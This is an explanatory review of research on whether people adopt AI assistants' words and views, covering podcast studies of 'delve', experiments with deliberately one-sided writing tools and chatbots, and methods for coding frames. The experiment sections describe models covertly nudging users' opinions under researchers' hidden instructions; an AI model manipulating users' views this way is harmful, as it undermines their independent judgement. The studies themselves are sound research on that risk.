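| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |

Only the rise in science and technology is clearly distinguishable from zero. Removing the ten shows that used "delve" most left that increase almost unchanged, so a few hosts do not explain it. People who talk about science and technology probably encountered ChatGPT's prose earlier and more often than people who talk about sport. Ezequiel Lopez-Lopez, a co-author, suggested to Worldcrunch that scientists are especially exposed because many are not native English speakers and use AI to explain complex ideas in English. But the study did not measure what the speakers had read or whether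 they used ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether they picked up the word directly from ChatGPT or second-hand.

The gap peaked around the middle of 2024. By then, "delve" had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI had made GPT-4o, which uses the word less, available for free. In written abstracts, authors may have deleted "delve" from generated text, as Geng and Trotta suggested. Podcast guests have no draft to edit, so a fall in the use of "delve" in unscripted speech suggests that people changed their own choice of words. They may have avoided the word because it sounded like AI, or come across it less often.

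In sports podcasts, "delve" ended up 38% below its counterfactual without ever having risen, although the interval is wide enough to include no change. This does not fit a simple pattern of adoption followed by rejection. People who had always used the word might have dropped it once it became embarrassing, which would also explain why it fell below its old level elsewhere. Alternatively, the counterfactual may have drifted, because by early 2026 it relied on donors that had matched "delve" more than three years earlier, and the matching becomes less reliable with time.

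### Other words that ChatGPT favours

A single famous word could have risen by accident, so Yakura and colleagues examined 3,535 word stems in the science and technology podcasts. A stem groups forms such as "delve", "delves" and "delving". They built a synthetic control for each and fitted a line to the monthly gap between the observed and synthetic frequencies, allowing the line to bend when ChatGPT was released:

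gap = a + b × t + c × (t − release date)

Here t is time in years, and the last term applies only after the release. The number c measures how much faster or slower the gap grew from then on. A word that was already rising at a steady rate has a c near zero, because its donors and the earlier slope b account for the rise.

c was positive for 28 of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores (the top 1%) and negative for the other eight. The researchers call a change "credible" when its range of plausible values excludes zero, which was true of 13 of the 28 increases and two of the eight decreases. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" rose and stayed up. "Underscore" fell, although it is one of the words ChatGPT adds most often to abstracts.

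The average c for these 36 words was 0.030. The gap is in base-10 logarithms, so this amounts to about 11% extra use after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report that the typical word peaked about 50% above its counterfactual, but that figure takes each word at its highest point. The 11% figure is a better guide to the average change over the first 18 months.

The increase was larger for words that ChatGPT favoured more strongly. The average c was 0.013 for the top 10% of words by GPT score, 0.015 for the top 5% and 0.025 for the top 2%. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the words, the average for the top 1% rarely exceeded 0.013. This comparison across scores is close to the graded test that Han proposed, and it is stronger evidence than the rise of "delve" alone. The words that ChatGPT tends to remove did not become rarer in speech, so people seem to have adopted some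 of the words it favours without giving up the ones it removes.

Yakura and colleagues then tested whether the change began with ChatGPT by repeating the analysis for every possible month, as if the release had happened then. For the 28 false dates whose 18-month follow-up ended before the real release, the average c for the top 36 words was almost exactly zero. It was 0.033 at the real date and peaked at 0.042 for September 2023, as one might expect if people needed time to pick up the words.

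The p-value for this test is 0.034 (1/29), again the lowest that the number of comparisons allows. The 28 false dates provide less evidence than 28 separate experiments would, because neighbouring dates share most of their data. Even so, the test makes it hard to explain the increase as a trend that was already under way. It cannot rule out another cause that arrived at about the same time as ChatGPT and raised the use of the same words, though it is hard to think of one.

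### Did ChatGPT change the comparison words too?

A synthetic control works only if ChatGPT has not changed how often people say the donor words. This is hard to guarantee, because millions of people talking to a chatbot could change the use of almost any word. If ChatGPT leads people to say a donor word such as "convey" less often, the counterfactual for "delve" will be too low and the estimated effect too large. The bias runs the other way if they say it more often.

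Yakura and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out. To make it less likely, they excluded near-synonyms and words with high or low GPT scores from the donors. They also argue that even if ChatGPT affected the donors, the gap between the words it strongly favours and the words it treats neutrally would still reflect its preferences. This is a good defence of the claim that those preferences reached speech, but not of the estimated size of the effect. If ChatGPT did change how often people used the donor words, the true figure for "delve" might be well above or below 44%.

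The use of donor words can also change for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. "Dose" has about a fifth of the weight in the counterfactual for "delve". Yakura and colleagues found that "vaccine" became much less common after the pandemic, and if talk of vaccine doses faded too, "dose" would have lowered the counterfactual. It is somewhat reassuring that "delve" also stood out in versions of the analysis with different donors and weights.

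The same team repeated the analysis on 360,445 academic talks from the YouTube channels of research institutions. Use of "delve" rose again (p = 0.010), as did use of "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous". This shows that the pattern is not limited to podcasts, but the talks are weaker evidence that speakers have adopted these words, because academics often read from notes or a script that a model may have helped to write.

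### The Florida State study

Anderson and colleagues, at Florida State University, used a much smaller collection, drawn from 17 popular science and technology podcasts, including *Lex Fridman* and *EconTalk*. They checked a sample episode of each podcast for unscripted talk. For each show, they took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, which they excluded as a year of transition. The collection had 1,326 episodes and 22.1 million words, about half from each period.

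Their targets were 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 of which occurred in the podcasts. They compared these with 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". For each word, they divided its frequency after 2022 by its frequency before and took the logarithm. They then averaged these logarithms, giving more weight to more frequent words, up to a limit.

The weighted average change was 0.210 for the target words and 0.033 for the synonyms. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to increases of about 23% and 3%. Only the first is statistically significant. Use of 42 synonyms rose and use of 45 fell, which suggests that podcast speech had not simply become more formal.

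The results for single words were mixed. Fourteen of the 20 words became more frequent, but the increase was significant only for "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". The 47% increase for "delve" was not significant, while the decreases of 18% for "realm" and 25% for "crucial" were. Anderson and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so about one of the 20 words would be expected to show a significant change by chance even if usage had stayed the same.

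Another weakness of the design is that equal numbers of episodes did not produce equal amounts of speech. *Lex Fridman* supplied 2.25 million words before 2022 and 3.61 million after, so its share of the collection grew from about 21% to 31%. If its host and guests favour certain words, those words would become more common overall even if nobody changed how they talked. The tests for single words also treat each use as independent, although one guest may say "realm" a dozen times in an hour. Counting how many episodes contain a word (its document frequency) would have avoided this second problem.

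Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no counterfactual and that many of the words they tracked had been rising in writing before ChatGPT. Some episodes also include scripted advertisements or questions that the host prepared. Tom Juzek, one of the three authors, later said in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that "causality is really hard to show".

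### Where the two studies agree and clash

Anderson and colleagues found that use of "delve" rose 47% in science and technology podcasts, and Yakura and colleagues found a rise of 44%, but only the second result is significant. The figures are similar partly by luck, because the 47% is a plain change over time and the 44% is a difference from a counterfactual. The results differ in significance mainly because of the amount of data. "Delve" is rare in conversation, and the rates that Anderson and colleagues give imply only about 30 uses before 2022 and 50 after, so the difference could easily be chance. Their later period also runs into 2025, when "delve" was already falling, while the 44% covers six months near its peak.

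"Boast" and "surpass" also rose clearly in both studies. "Crucial" had one of the clearest increases in Yakura and colleagues' study but became significantly rarer in the Florida State podcasts. "Groundbreaking" also rose credibly in the larger study but fell by 41% in the smaller one, though not significantly.

The teams' different measures may explain part of this. A word can become rarer and still be more common than its synthetic control if the donor words used to build that control fell further. The 17 shows may also differ from the thousands in the larger collection, and a few regular speakers can strongly affect the results. Nobody has tested which explanation is right for "crucial".

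The two studies also chose their words differently. Yakura and colleagues had models revise old texts to find their words, without looking at whether people had begun to use them more. Anderson and colleagues drew on research on words that had already become more common in writing or had attracted attention. Only about half of Anderson and colleagues' 20 words are among the 36 that Yakura and colleagues scored highest. "Realm", "align" and "significant" are not among those 36, so the fall in "realm" does not contradict Yakura and colleagues' larger study, and the results for "align" and "significant" do not add to the evidence for it.

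The larger study is better evidence on whether ChatGPT caused the increase, because it has a counterfactual and a test of timing. The smaller one was done by an independent team, used a different method and compared the words directly with synonyms. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of research on language and perception, describes the second study as finding "the same convergence" as the first. This is fair for the words taken together but leaves out the disagreement over "crucial".

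### Other speakers and other languages

Both studies cover English-language podcasts, whose hosts and guests are used to speaking in public. Speech at home or at work may have changed less, or later. The rise in the general sample was small and uncertain, which is a reason not to assume that most speakers picked up "delve", even at its peak.

Outside English, the available evidence comes from writing. Juzek compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024 in 34 languages, tracking the 20 content words that a model most overused in each. These words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average increase of 15.1%, while matched comparison words fell by 4.5%. The increase was 88.9% in Romanian and 70.8% in German. Journalists may have used models to write or translate some of these articles, so the figures do not show that Romanian or German speakers have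 changed how they talk. There seems to be no comparable study of unscripted speech in another language, and no independent reanalysis of the synthetic control for English.

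## What do experiments show about picking up an assistant's words and views?

In experiments, unlike podcast studies, researchers randomly assign the wording or argument each participant gets from a model, then compare what participants say afterwards. A common source, such as a news story that everyone has read, should affect all the groups equally, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

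### A picture game with a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind alongside their podcast study. They preregistered it, putting their plan on record in advance, and recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded four for colour vision deficiency, leaving 496.

Each participant played 12 rounds of a game with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. In each round, the participant saw six pictures and read the chatbot's description of one, which mentioned an object, an activity and an attribute. The participant guessed which picture the chatbot had described, learned the right answer, and then described that picture aloud.

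The researchers prepared 18 pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug" or "fix" and "repair". Each participant's game covered nine pairs. The chatbot used only one word from each pair, chosen at random, and used it four times. Some participants read "cup" and others read "mug" for the same object.

During the game, participants said a word in 61% of cases when the chatbot had used it and in 17% when the chatbot had used its synonym. This might have been cooperation, since people in conversation tend to settle on shared names for things. To test this, participants spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles, then described new pictures for a future player, without the chatbot. They still used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and its synonym in 23%.

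That gap of 35 percentage points is the difference between reading one word and reading its alternative. Nobody played without a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have said "mug" on their own. If both words in a pair influence people equally, the rate without a chatbot would be about midway between the two figures, or roughly 40%, and the chatbot would have raised the use of its word by about 18 points.

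Finally, participants saw both words beside a picture and chose the one they preferred. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. The preference was weaker than in free speech, perhaps because the chatbot had mainly made its word come to mind faster, which matters less when both words are on the screen. Just before this task, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language, and the question could have affected their choices. Only 15 people (3%) had noticed the pattern, so deliberate imitation is an unlikely explanation.

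The experiment shows that people can carry a chatbot's wording into their own speech, at least for a few minutes. It took place in a single session, so it cannot show whether they would still say "mug" a week later. Participants presumably knew all the words already, and switching from "cup" to "mug" is easier than adopting a word one rarely says, such as "delve". The final descriptions were also much like those in the game, which may have reminded participants of the chatbot's words. Yakura and colleagues say the effect is about as large as in experiments where two people talk to each other. Chatbots may therefore influence each person's word choice no more than another person would, though they talk to more people.

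### Writing with a one-sided model

Other experiments have tested whether people adopt a model's position on an issue. In an early one, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A third wrote alone. The rest had a writing tool, built on OpenAI's older GPT-3 model, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the tool argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

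Independent judges then rated the sentences. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. People whose tool favored one side were about twice as likely to argue that side. The ratios for the two sides come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the 28% would have risen to about 44%, rather than doubling to 56%.

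Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from the tool. Those who finished quickly moved furthest towards the tool's side, but even those who spent four to six minutes on their posts moved significantly.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable tool said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Cohen's d measures effect size as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. It was 0.22 for this group and 0.19 for the group with the critical tool, and values around 0.2 usually count as small. For the opinions expressed in the posts, d was about 0.5. Researchers who judge opinion change from texts written with a model can therefore overestimate how far the writers have changed their minds.

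Participants took the survey in the same session, so the experiment did not measure how long the shift lasted. None of the groups received a warning, and most people did not notice that the tool's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the tool noticed, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

### Warnings did not help

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, later tested newer models, more topics and the effect of warnings. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

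In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and some read a list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, those who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone cannot explain the whole shift. One possible explanation is that people infer their opinions partly from what they have just written, but Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism.

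About 30% of the people who were offered suggestions accepted none of them. Dolan and Scientific American both report that these people's attitudes also shifted. But Williams-Ceci said that attitudes shifted "even including" them, which might only mean that the group average still moved when the researchers counted them.

In the second experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This baseline is better than that of Jakesch and colleagues, who asked participants about their earlier opinions only after the writing task. People who wrote with biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and people who wrote alone did not. Some participants were warned about the bias beforehand and others immediately afterwards, but neither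 warning reduced the shift. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so there is less evidence that the shift lasts than that the warnings failed.

### Chatbots that appeal to values

The writing tools in these experiments favoured one side. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether framing alone could change a policy preference. Their 336 American participants rated, from 1 to 8, how much the country should spend on defence. They then had at least six exchanges with one of three chatbots and rated it again.

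| Chatbot | Its instructions | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | Persuade the user to support a smaller budget, using fiscal conservatism | −0.44 |
| Neutral | Ask balanced questions and avoid persuasion | −0.25 |
| Increase | Persuade the user to support a larger budget, using fiscal conservatism | +0.18 |

The Increase group differed significantly from the neutral group, by 0.43 points. The Decrease group did not, because people who talked to the neutral chatbot also came to favour lower spending. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, and the researchers did not test a warning.

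Wise and colleagues conclude that framing alone was enough, but their design cannot show this. They told two of the chatbots to persuade and the third not to, so any effect of the frame cannot be separated from the effect of trying to persuade. Both persuasive chatbots also appealed to the same value and differed mainly in the policy they recommended. A cleaner test would keep the recommendation fixed and vary the reason for it. For example, two chatbots could argue for a smaller defence budget, one to reduce the national debt and the other to pay for schools.

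The study also lost 178 of its 514 recruits to connection errors, too few exchanges or unfinished surveys. If people were more likely to leave when they disliked a chatbot's argument, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from the position a chatbot recommends. They count 12 of 35 conservatives as favouring an increase after talking to the Decrease chatbot, and 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one. Among liberals, 7 of 62 lowered their rating after talking to the Increase chatbot, compared with 9 of 68 after the neutral one. These differences are too small to show that the persuasive chatbots drove people away.

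### Did the reasons change?

An effect on attitudes is poor evidence about frames, because a rating scale records which side people take and how strongly, while a frame also concerns why they take it. In the waiting-list case, a reader might support the sale of places because of personal liberty before asking an assistant and because of efficiency afterwards. A survey of only whether readers were for or against the sales would record no change. Another reader might turn against the sales but still argue entirely about efficiency.

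In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked at what people argued as well as which side they took. They analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, using language models to sort passages into 20 topics, such as mental health. A topic was more likely to appear in the finished post if it had appeared in the tool's suggestions, even when the researchers excluded text that writers had accepted directly.

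Their interviews with 19 people who used a similar tool suggest how this happens. Suggestions appeared within a second or two of a pause, often before people had worked out what to say, so people judged the model's idea instead of looking for their own. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment. Another already agreed with the tool's criticism of social media but said, "I probably would've given a different reason why its harmful." An attitude survey would probably miss a change in someone's reasons when their position stays the same.

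Topics are close to reasons, but the link between the tool's topics and the writers' is weaker evidence of cause than the original experiment, because the researchers assigned the tool's side at random but not its topics. A writer who mentions loneliness is likely to get suggestions about loneliness, so some of the link must come from the writer's influence on the tool. The suggestions were also on the screen as people wrote, whereas Yakura and colleagues took the chatbot away before their final test.

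Wise and colleagues came closer to measuring frames, because participants explained their ratings in their own words before and after the conversation. The researchers coded these explanations for 14 values, including security, efficiency and patriotism, and classified 125 of the 336 participants (37%) as having "reframed" their position. But they break this count down only by political group, not by chatbot. Without a separate figure for the neutral chatbot, readers cannot tell whether the two persuasive ones caused any of the reframing, and one of the paper's examples of reframing comes from a person who talked to the neutral one. The category also includes any change of values, even to a value the chatbot had not used. Some of the counts are also inconsistent. The total for liberals who became more entrenched is 36, but the figures for the separate chatbots sum to 43.

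Bhat and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI writing tool led people to describe themselves from a different perspective. Wise and colleagues cite one in which partisan models used different frames, such as security or fairness, and changed people's budget choices. A direct test of whether people adopt an assistant's frames would assign the frame at random, keep the recommended position the same, and ask people to explain their views some days later without the model. Coders who did not know which frame each person had met would then identify the frames in the explanations. Until researchers have such results for public issues, the claim that people take frames from assistants rests largely on analogy with findings about words and attitudes.

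### From one person to a whole population

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that many people using the same biased model would shift a population's position on a policy. This is possible, but the experiments do not establish it because they control conditions that vary widely in ordinary life.

Researchers assigned the exposure and, in the writing experiments, made the models one-sided on purpose. In the 2023 study, 86% of the full sentences the tool suggested supported the intended side. Without instructions to take a side, an assistant may lean less, or the leanings of different assistants may partly cancel out. *IssueBench* (2025) provides about 2.5 million test prompts on 212 political issues, based on real conversations between users and models. Researchers can use it to measure the slant of answers to realistic requests,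 but they would still need to know how many people read those answers.

Researchers also chose the topic. Jakesch and colleagues picked social media partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Outside an experiment, people decide what to ask about, and those who ask an assistant about the hospital may already have followed the story closely. They may be harder to influence than the average participant. But people have had less time to form settled views on a new controversy, which could make them easier to influence.

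Participants in these experiments mostly didn't hear competing views. Those in the 2023 study wrote their posts with one tool, those in the defence study talked to one chatbot, and neither group heard someone else make the opposite case before answering. Readers of the local newspaper would also hear from the hospital, angry patients and their own friends, any of whom might influence them more than the assistant or repeat its framing.

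Effects may also fade, and all these experiments measured them soon after people used the model. But they may not fade quickly. Wise and colleagues cite a large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which some effects of persuasive chatbots lasted for weeks. Repeated use could also strengthen an effect that would otherwise disappear.

A rough calculation shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose an assistant's answer makes a person 20 percentage points more likely to call the sale of hospital places unfair. If one in ten letter writers consults the assistant and half of the effect remains when they write, the share of letters calling the sale unfair rises by one percentage point (0.10 × 20 × 0.5). A newspaper that receives 100 letters would expect one more such letter, far too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

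This calculation leaves out people who pick up an assistant's words and views second-hand, from other people. Including them could make the effect on the population much larger than one point. Experiments that keep participants apart cannot measure this spread, so they may understate the total effect of assistants as easily as overstate it.

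## How can a frame be measured when it has no fixed wording?

A program can count every "delve" in a million podcast episodes, but it can't search for a single word to find every text that frames the sale of hospital places as a matter of efficiency. A letter to the newspaper might use that frame without mentioning efficiency, arguing only that a retired man can wait for a new hip more easily than a roofer who can't work without one. Opponents also often use the same words. Supporters of the sales write that patients deserve a choice, and critics write that a patient who can't pay the rent has no real choice.

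Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, tested how well word counts can classify American news about the 2022 outbreak of mpox, formerly called monkeypox. They trained a simple classifier that learns which words go with which label and ignores their order. It was good at recognising articles mainly about mpox, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 against a human coder's labels. For seven frames in the same coverage, its average kappa was only 0.28.

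Longer word lists don't solve the problem. *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* (2020) lists the words that are unusually common in articles with each of several general frames. For "capacity and resources" they include "computer", "airport" and "trains", and for "cultural identity" they include "theater", "Saturdays" and "212", Manhattan's area code. These words mostly show what the articles were about rather than how they presented an issue.

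### Coding by hand

The oldest method is to have people read the texts. Researchers study a sample and write a codebook that defines each frame, with examples and rules for doubtful cases. At least two people then use it independently to record whether each frame appears in each text. From these records, researchers can calculate a frame's document frequency as they would a word's.

To check whether the coders agree by more than luck, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

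κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 letters and each finds the efficiency frame in ten. If they had picked their ten at random, they would agree on 82 letters on average, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Despite this 90% agreement, both coders find the frame in only five of the 15 letters in which either does.

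Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of coders. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coded samples of 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They agreed on 90% of texts when looking for commercial issues and 72% when looking for gun control, yet alpha was about the same (0.37 and 0.41), because commercial issues were rare in the sample. This is a problem for studies of uptake, because a frame that is just starting to spread is also rare.

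Kunjar and colleagues had two people code 100 mpox articles for the seven frames. Their average kappa rose from 0.57 in the first round to 0.84 in the second, after they had discussed their disagreements. Discussion can clear up a vague definition, but it can also lead coders to adopt each other's habits. Two people may also agree on a frame that comes from their own first impressions of the issue, which Kunjar and colleagues call a "coder frame". Having a newcomer code the articles with only the codebook would better test whether the written rules are enough.

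### Schemes that fit any issue

A codebook written for the waiting-list case would be of little use in the next controversy. *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2014) therefore proposes 14 general dimensions, plus "other", for all policy debates. Researchers can place more specific frames within these dimensions. For example, the argument that the death penalty may kill innocent people belongs under fairness.

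*The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) contains news articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage, annotated with this scheme. Later versions added gun control, the death penalty and climate. Because the labels are the same for every issue, researchers can compare a new dispute with older ones, or train a classifier on articles that people have already annotated.

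Coding by general dimensions loses detail. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025) reports the criticism that categories such as "economic" are too broad to separate a frame from an issue. The waiting-list case would have this problem too. Efficiency arguments would be split between "economic" and "capacity and resources". The "fairness and equality" dimension covers both the distribution of resources and the balance between people's rights, so it could include both "the rich are jumping the line" and "it's wrong to stop a poor patient from selling what is hers". If the letters moved from the first argument to the second, the share coded as fairness would not change. The general dimensions are useful for comparisons with older debates, but a study of uptake needs to count the specific frames within them.

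### Language models as coders

Researchers can also give a language model the codebook and one text at a time, and ask which frames are present. Kunjar and colleagues tried several models on their 100 articles and compared the results with one human coder's final labels. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 did best.

| Frame in mpox news | Two people, first round (kappa) | Two people, second round | Word-count classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.0 |
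|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Sexual stigma and transmission | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Epidemic preparedness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Global relations | 0.39 | 0.71 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Average of all seven frames | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

Two models that anyone can download and run did worse, averaging about 0.5, and they often flagged frames the human coder had not found. False positives like these are especially harmful when a frame is rare. If 5% of letters use a frame and the model wrongly flags 10% of the rest, about two thirds of the letters it flags will be errors.

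Kunjar and colleagues conclude that people code frames more reliably than models, but they compared Claude, which had only a prompt, with two people who had talked through their disagreements. Before that discussion, the two people agreed with each other slightly less than Claude agreed with the final labels.

Nakamura and colleagues made the comparison more even by applying the same codebooks as 13 models without discussing the texts with one another. On the seven tasks where the three people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the people's average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Trained coders would probably have agreed with one another more, so these results do not show that models match experts. Also, only some of the tasks resemble frame coding. The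 tasks range from simple topics such as taxes to "emotive rhetoric", on which the three people agreed no more than chance would predict.

People and models tended to have trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with them about as closely, although two small models got worse. The three people had written the new rules and were rereading the same texts, which must have helped them but can't explain why the models improved. A vague codebook therefore seems to limit accuracy more than the choice between recent models does.

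Some texts remain ambiguous however good the rules are, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting the frame's share as a range. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as lacking the frame, and the upper bound counts every one as having it. If 20 of 100 letters clearly use the efficiency frame, 70 clearly don't, and 10 could go either way, the frame's share is between 20% and 30%. A reported rise from 22% to 27% would then be weak evidence that the frame had spread. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among models to estimate which texts are likely ambiguous, then correct that estimate with a random sample that people have checked, so people don't have to judge every text.

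All of this depends on a fixed list of frames. In *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025), a model instead described each article's issue-specific frame in a few words, which produced over 56,000 different labels, few of them used more than once. If the same frame gets a different label in each article, counting labels can't show whether that frame is becoming more common.

### Clusters and quoted phrases

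When researchers don't know which frames to expect, they can use software to group the texts. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. A clustering program then groups texts with similar numbers and lists the typical words and texts in each group. People still have to interpret the groups.

The usual error in clustering texts is to mistake a subject for a frame. Clustering may group letters for and against the sales because both mention kidney donors, or separate two efficiency arguments because they concern different patients. When Kunjar and colleagues clustered 2,224 mpox articles, the groups overlapped with four of their seven frames, but each group was only a list of keywords, with no cause, judgement or remedy. Anthis and colleagues addressed this by reading the most typical texts in each group and asking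 57 AI professionals about the topics, so their frames came from interpretation as much as from clustering.

A search can also start from known examples of a frame. *Semantic Matching Against a Corpus* (2018) searched for sentences that matched the meaning of 30 statements from the immigration part of the Media Frames Corpus codebook. According to the paper, this search was unlikely to find most of the relevant passages, because many express a frame in ways far removed from the codebook's examples. Embeddings have improved since then, but the letter about the roofer would still be hard to match with a general statement about efficiency.

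Phrase tracking follows copied wording, so it doesn't have to identify meaning. Jure Leskovec, Lars Backstrom and Jon Kleinberg developed the best-known system, MemeTracker, in 2009. It extracts quoted phrases from news stories and blogs, links phrases that share many words, and divides the resulting network into clusters of variants. It then counts how often each cluster appears over time. Stanford SNAP's *About MemeTracker*, the project's own page, reports a scale of around 900,000 stories and posts a day and more than 17 million phrases. Stanford SNAP's *Visualizations and plots* shows a cluster with 61 variants of "lipstick on a pig".

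In the summary of a talk at Harvard University (2010), Leskovec reported that attention to a phrase typically peaked in blogs 2.5 hours after it peaked in the news media. If assistants gave the waiting-list dispute a distinctive phrase, phrase tracking could follow it from one outlet to another. But it would miss anyone who made the same argument in different words, and it would count critics who quoted the phrase only to attack it.

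### From a score for words to a score for frames

Once coders have labelled the texts, frames can be compared using the log-odds ratio that Yakura and colleagues used for words. Suppose the efficiency frame occurs in 40% of assistants' answers about the waiting list and 10% of human texts. The odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, for the answers and 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, for the human texts. The odds for the answers are six times as high, which gives a score of about 1.8, the natural logarithm of 6. With 100 texts of each kind, the 95% interval for the score runs from about 1.0 to 2.6, so the odds could be about three to 13 times as high.

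Comparing assistants with human writers is harder for frames than for words, because having models revise human texts doesn't work for frames. A model that polishes a letter about fairness will usually keep that frame, which reveals little about the frames it would use in its own answers. Researchers therefore have to compare assistants' answers with separate human texts, which may differ in length and purpose. An answer that gives a paragraph to each side contains the fairness, liberty and efficiency frames at once, so document frequency might make assistants seem to favour every frame. Coding the main frame of each text as well would help to show whether assistants really emphasise one of them.

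The human baseline also has to come from texts that people wrote before many of them consulted assistants about the issue. Researchers studying "delve" have decades of abstracts from before ChatGPT, but for the waiting-list sales they might have only two days of texts. The earliest texts are mostly news reports, the hospital's statement and reactions from people close to the case, who are hardly typical of the public. Letters from the following week represent more people, but some of the writers will have asked an assistant first. If uptake has already doubled the frame's share in human texts to 20%, the score drops from 1.8 to about 1.0, and the assistants look less distinctive because people have adopted their framing.

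Older debates about organ sales or private surgery offer plenty of texts, but their mix of frames may differ because nobody in the waiting-list case loses an organ. Researchers could also ask people who haven't followed the story to write about it without an assistant, but they would have to do so early. None of these baselines is ideal, but the choice matters less if the efficiency frame scores well above zero against all of them.

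### When the coder shares the assistants' habits

Using a language model as the coder creates a circularity problem, because it may be the same model that answers the public's questions, or a closely related one. A model that often produces efficiency arguments may also code them as present in letters that barely hint at them. This error would make the letters seem to share the assistants' frame more than they do.

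If the coder makes this mistake equally often in all texts, the mistake exaggerates how common the frame is but doesn't create a rise over time. It also tends to shrink the difference between groups. Suppose the coder finds the frame in 90% of the texts that have it and in 10% of those that don't. True shares of 40% in one group and 10% in another would appear as 42% and 18%, and the score would fall from 1.8 to 1.2.

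Errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between assistants' answers and human letters. Suppose the frame occurs in 10% of both, but the coder wrongly reports it in 20% of the answers that lack it and only 5% of the letters that lack it, perhaps because it responds to the answers' polished style. With the same 90% detection rate, the measured shares would be 27% and 13.5%, giving a score of about 0.9 when the true score is zero. The frame would also seem to spread among the public as more people had a model draft their letters, even if their arguments stayed the same.

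In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) studied posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They had Alibaba's model Qwen identify posts that made strong claims about agents as a group. Claude then recoded 100 of the posts. It confirmed only 19 of the 50 that Qwen had identified and added none from the other 50, so the choice of model changed the count by more than half. Qwen also found talk of threats in 19 of 21 such posts about events like new benchmark results. Cha and Kim point out that a model trained on many discussions of AI safety might produce this finding. They had planned to use a hand-coded sample but didn't, and they call the comparison between the two models "a consistency check, not a validity check".

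A validation set coded by people is the most direct remedy. The coders work without seeing the model's labels, and researchers use the results to estimate how often the model is wrong. They can then correct its counts:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With the error rates above, an observed share of 18% corrects to (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. The correction works only if the error rates are right for the texts being measured, so assistants' answers, early human texts and later human texts each need their own sample for estimating them. A rare frame needs a large sample, because 100 letters will contain only about five examples of a frame that occurs in 5% of letters.

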